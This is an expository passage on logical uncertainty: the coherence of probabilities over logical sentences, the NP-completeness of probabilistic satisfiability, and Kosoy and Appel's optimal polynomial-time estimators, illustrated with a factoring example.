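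A reasoner who has ruled out nothing can give both A and ¬A probability 0.9 by putting weight 0.8 on worlds where both are true, 0.1 on worlds where only A is true and 0.1 on worlds where only ¬A is true. Critics object that a coherence requirement that allows this has no content. Pettigrew also gives an account of when logical ignorance is irrational, so he does not rely on coherence alone.

Mercier and colleagues suggest "impossible worlds" of this kind as a way forward. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that they explain anything. He argues that a chess player who overlooks a checkmate need not have believed in an impossible situation where the move was safe. The player had the relevant information but failed to access it. This is a good objection to impossible worlds as a description of what people believe, but it matters less in logical induction, where a world is only a list of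 truth values used to limit a trader's losses.

*Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2020) criticises some proposals for replacing logical omniscience with another logical idealisation, and others for giving up logical competence altogether. The first criticism applies to Garber's requirement that agents be certain of every tautology, and the second to personally possible worlds with no restrictions.

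### When the calculation must also be fast

Even propositional coherence can be hard to check. Suppose someone gives probability 0.7 to each of these claims:

- A and B have different truth values.
- B and C have different truth values.
- A and C have different truth values.

Any two of these probabilities are compatible. But at most two of the claims can be true together, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, and here their sum is 2.1.

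Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether probabilities assigned to finitely many sentences of propositional logic are jointly coherent. With n elementary sentences, the truth table has 2^n rows, and the probabilities are coherent if and only if the rows can be weighted to give every listed sentence its assigned probability. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a similar extension problem in a much richer logic, but even the propositional problem is difficult.

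George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Checking is quick because, if any weighting works for k listed probabilities, one that uses at most k + 1 rows also works. Finding a weighting is hard because the problem includes ordinary satisfiability. A single sentence can have probability 1 exactly if some row makes it true.

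Some coherent assignments are quick to compute (this comparison is added here). For example, treating every elementary sentence as true gives a propositionally coherent assignment that is easy to evaluate. Non-dogmatism makes the task harder. If P is coherent and non-dogmatic for propositional logic, P(φ) is 0 exactly when no row of φ's truth table makes it true, so a fast test for P(φ) = 0 would also decide satisfiability quickly.

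Rough estimates are much easier. About 18,500 randomly chosen rows of a sentence's truth table are enough to estimate the share that make it true to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. But if only one of 2^100 rows makes the sentence true, the sample will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be 0, the same as for a contradiction.

### The most accurate fast estimate

In 2016 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a standard based on accuracy instead of coherence. A problem in their sense consists of a probability distribution over inputs x of each size k and a function f that gives the correct answer, here a number from 0 to 1. In a simplified version of their definition, a polynomial-time algorithm P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every polynomial-time algorithm Q,

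E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over inputs of size k, and ε(k) tends to 0 as k grows. No fast competitor can then keep a fixed advantage in average squared error.

For example, multiply two random k-bit primes and keep the product N only if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. One prime factor then leaves remainder 1 and the other leaves remainder 3. Let f(N) be 1 if the smaller factor leaves remainder 3, and 0 otherwise. Factoring N would give f(N), but nobody knows a fast way to do it. If no fast algorithm does noticeably better than chance, the constant estimate 1/2 is optimal, with an average squared error of 1/4. By contrast, 1/ln N is not an optimal estimate for "N is prime", because Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time primality test in 2002.

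No fast test can predict the error of an optimal estimator. Let S be a fast test with values from −1 to 1, and suppose the average of (f(x) − P(x)) · S(x) is at least 0.1 for infinitely many sizes. Adding 0.1 · S(x) to P(x) would then reduce the average squared error by at least 0.01 at those sizes, so P would not be optimal.

This fact implies calibration. If S picks out the inputs with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7, the average error on them must tend to 0, provided they remain a fixed share of all inputs. It also implies that the sum of the optimal estimates for f and g is optimal for f + g, so the estimates approximately obey the addition rule on average.

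Two optimal estimators P and P′ for the same problem must also agree on average. Their difference P − P′ is a fast test, so it cannot remain correlated with the errors of either estimator, and the average of (P(x) − P′(x))² tends to 0. The kind of disagreement that can arise between approximations of Solomonoff's prior therefore cannot persist between optimal estimators.

One limit of the definition is that it concerns averages over random inputs. Another is that its simplified form can be too strict when there is only one input of each size (an observation added here). An example is the claim, for each n, that the first digit of 3 ↑^n 3 is a 1. The constant estimate 0 has no error whenever the claim is false, and the constant estimate 1 has none whenever it is true. An optimal estimator would have to match both, so it would have to be nearly right for every large n. The estimate of about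 0.301 that the Benford test requires would therefore not be optimal. Averaging the errors over many sizes as well avoids this problem.

Optimal estimators may also be hard to find. One of Kosoy and Appel's existence theorems gives the estimator a short string of advice for each size, and possibly nobody knows what the string should be. Another applies when one can generate random inputs together with their answers. In the factoring example, one can generate a large sample by choosing the primes first, then select the fast program that does best on it. Nobody can produce a comparable sample of open conjectures with their answers.

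Proving that an estimate is optimal can be even harder. A proof that 1/2 is optimal in the factoring example would show that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor these numbers, which would settle whether P equals NP.

No fast algorithm P can be optimal for every problem either. The construction used for the program D gives a problem on which P is always wrong by at least 1/2, but which another fast algorithm can solve exactly by running P.

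The function f does not have to be computable, so f(φ) could be P∞(φ), the limiting probability of φ under some coherent assignment (an application suggested here). An optimal estimator for this problem, if one exists, would on average come as close to the coherent probabilities as any fast algorithm can. A limit-computable assignment would then be useful as a standard of accuracy. But for sentences that PA leaves undecided, nobody could generate examples with known values of P∞, so the sampling method would not find the estimator.
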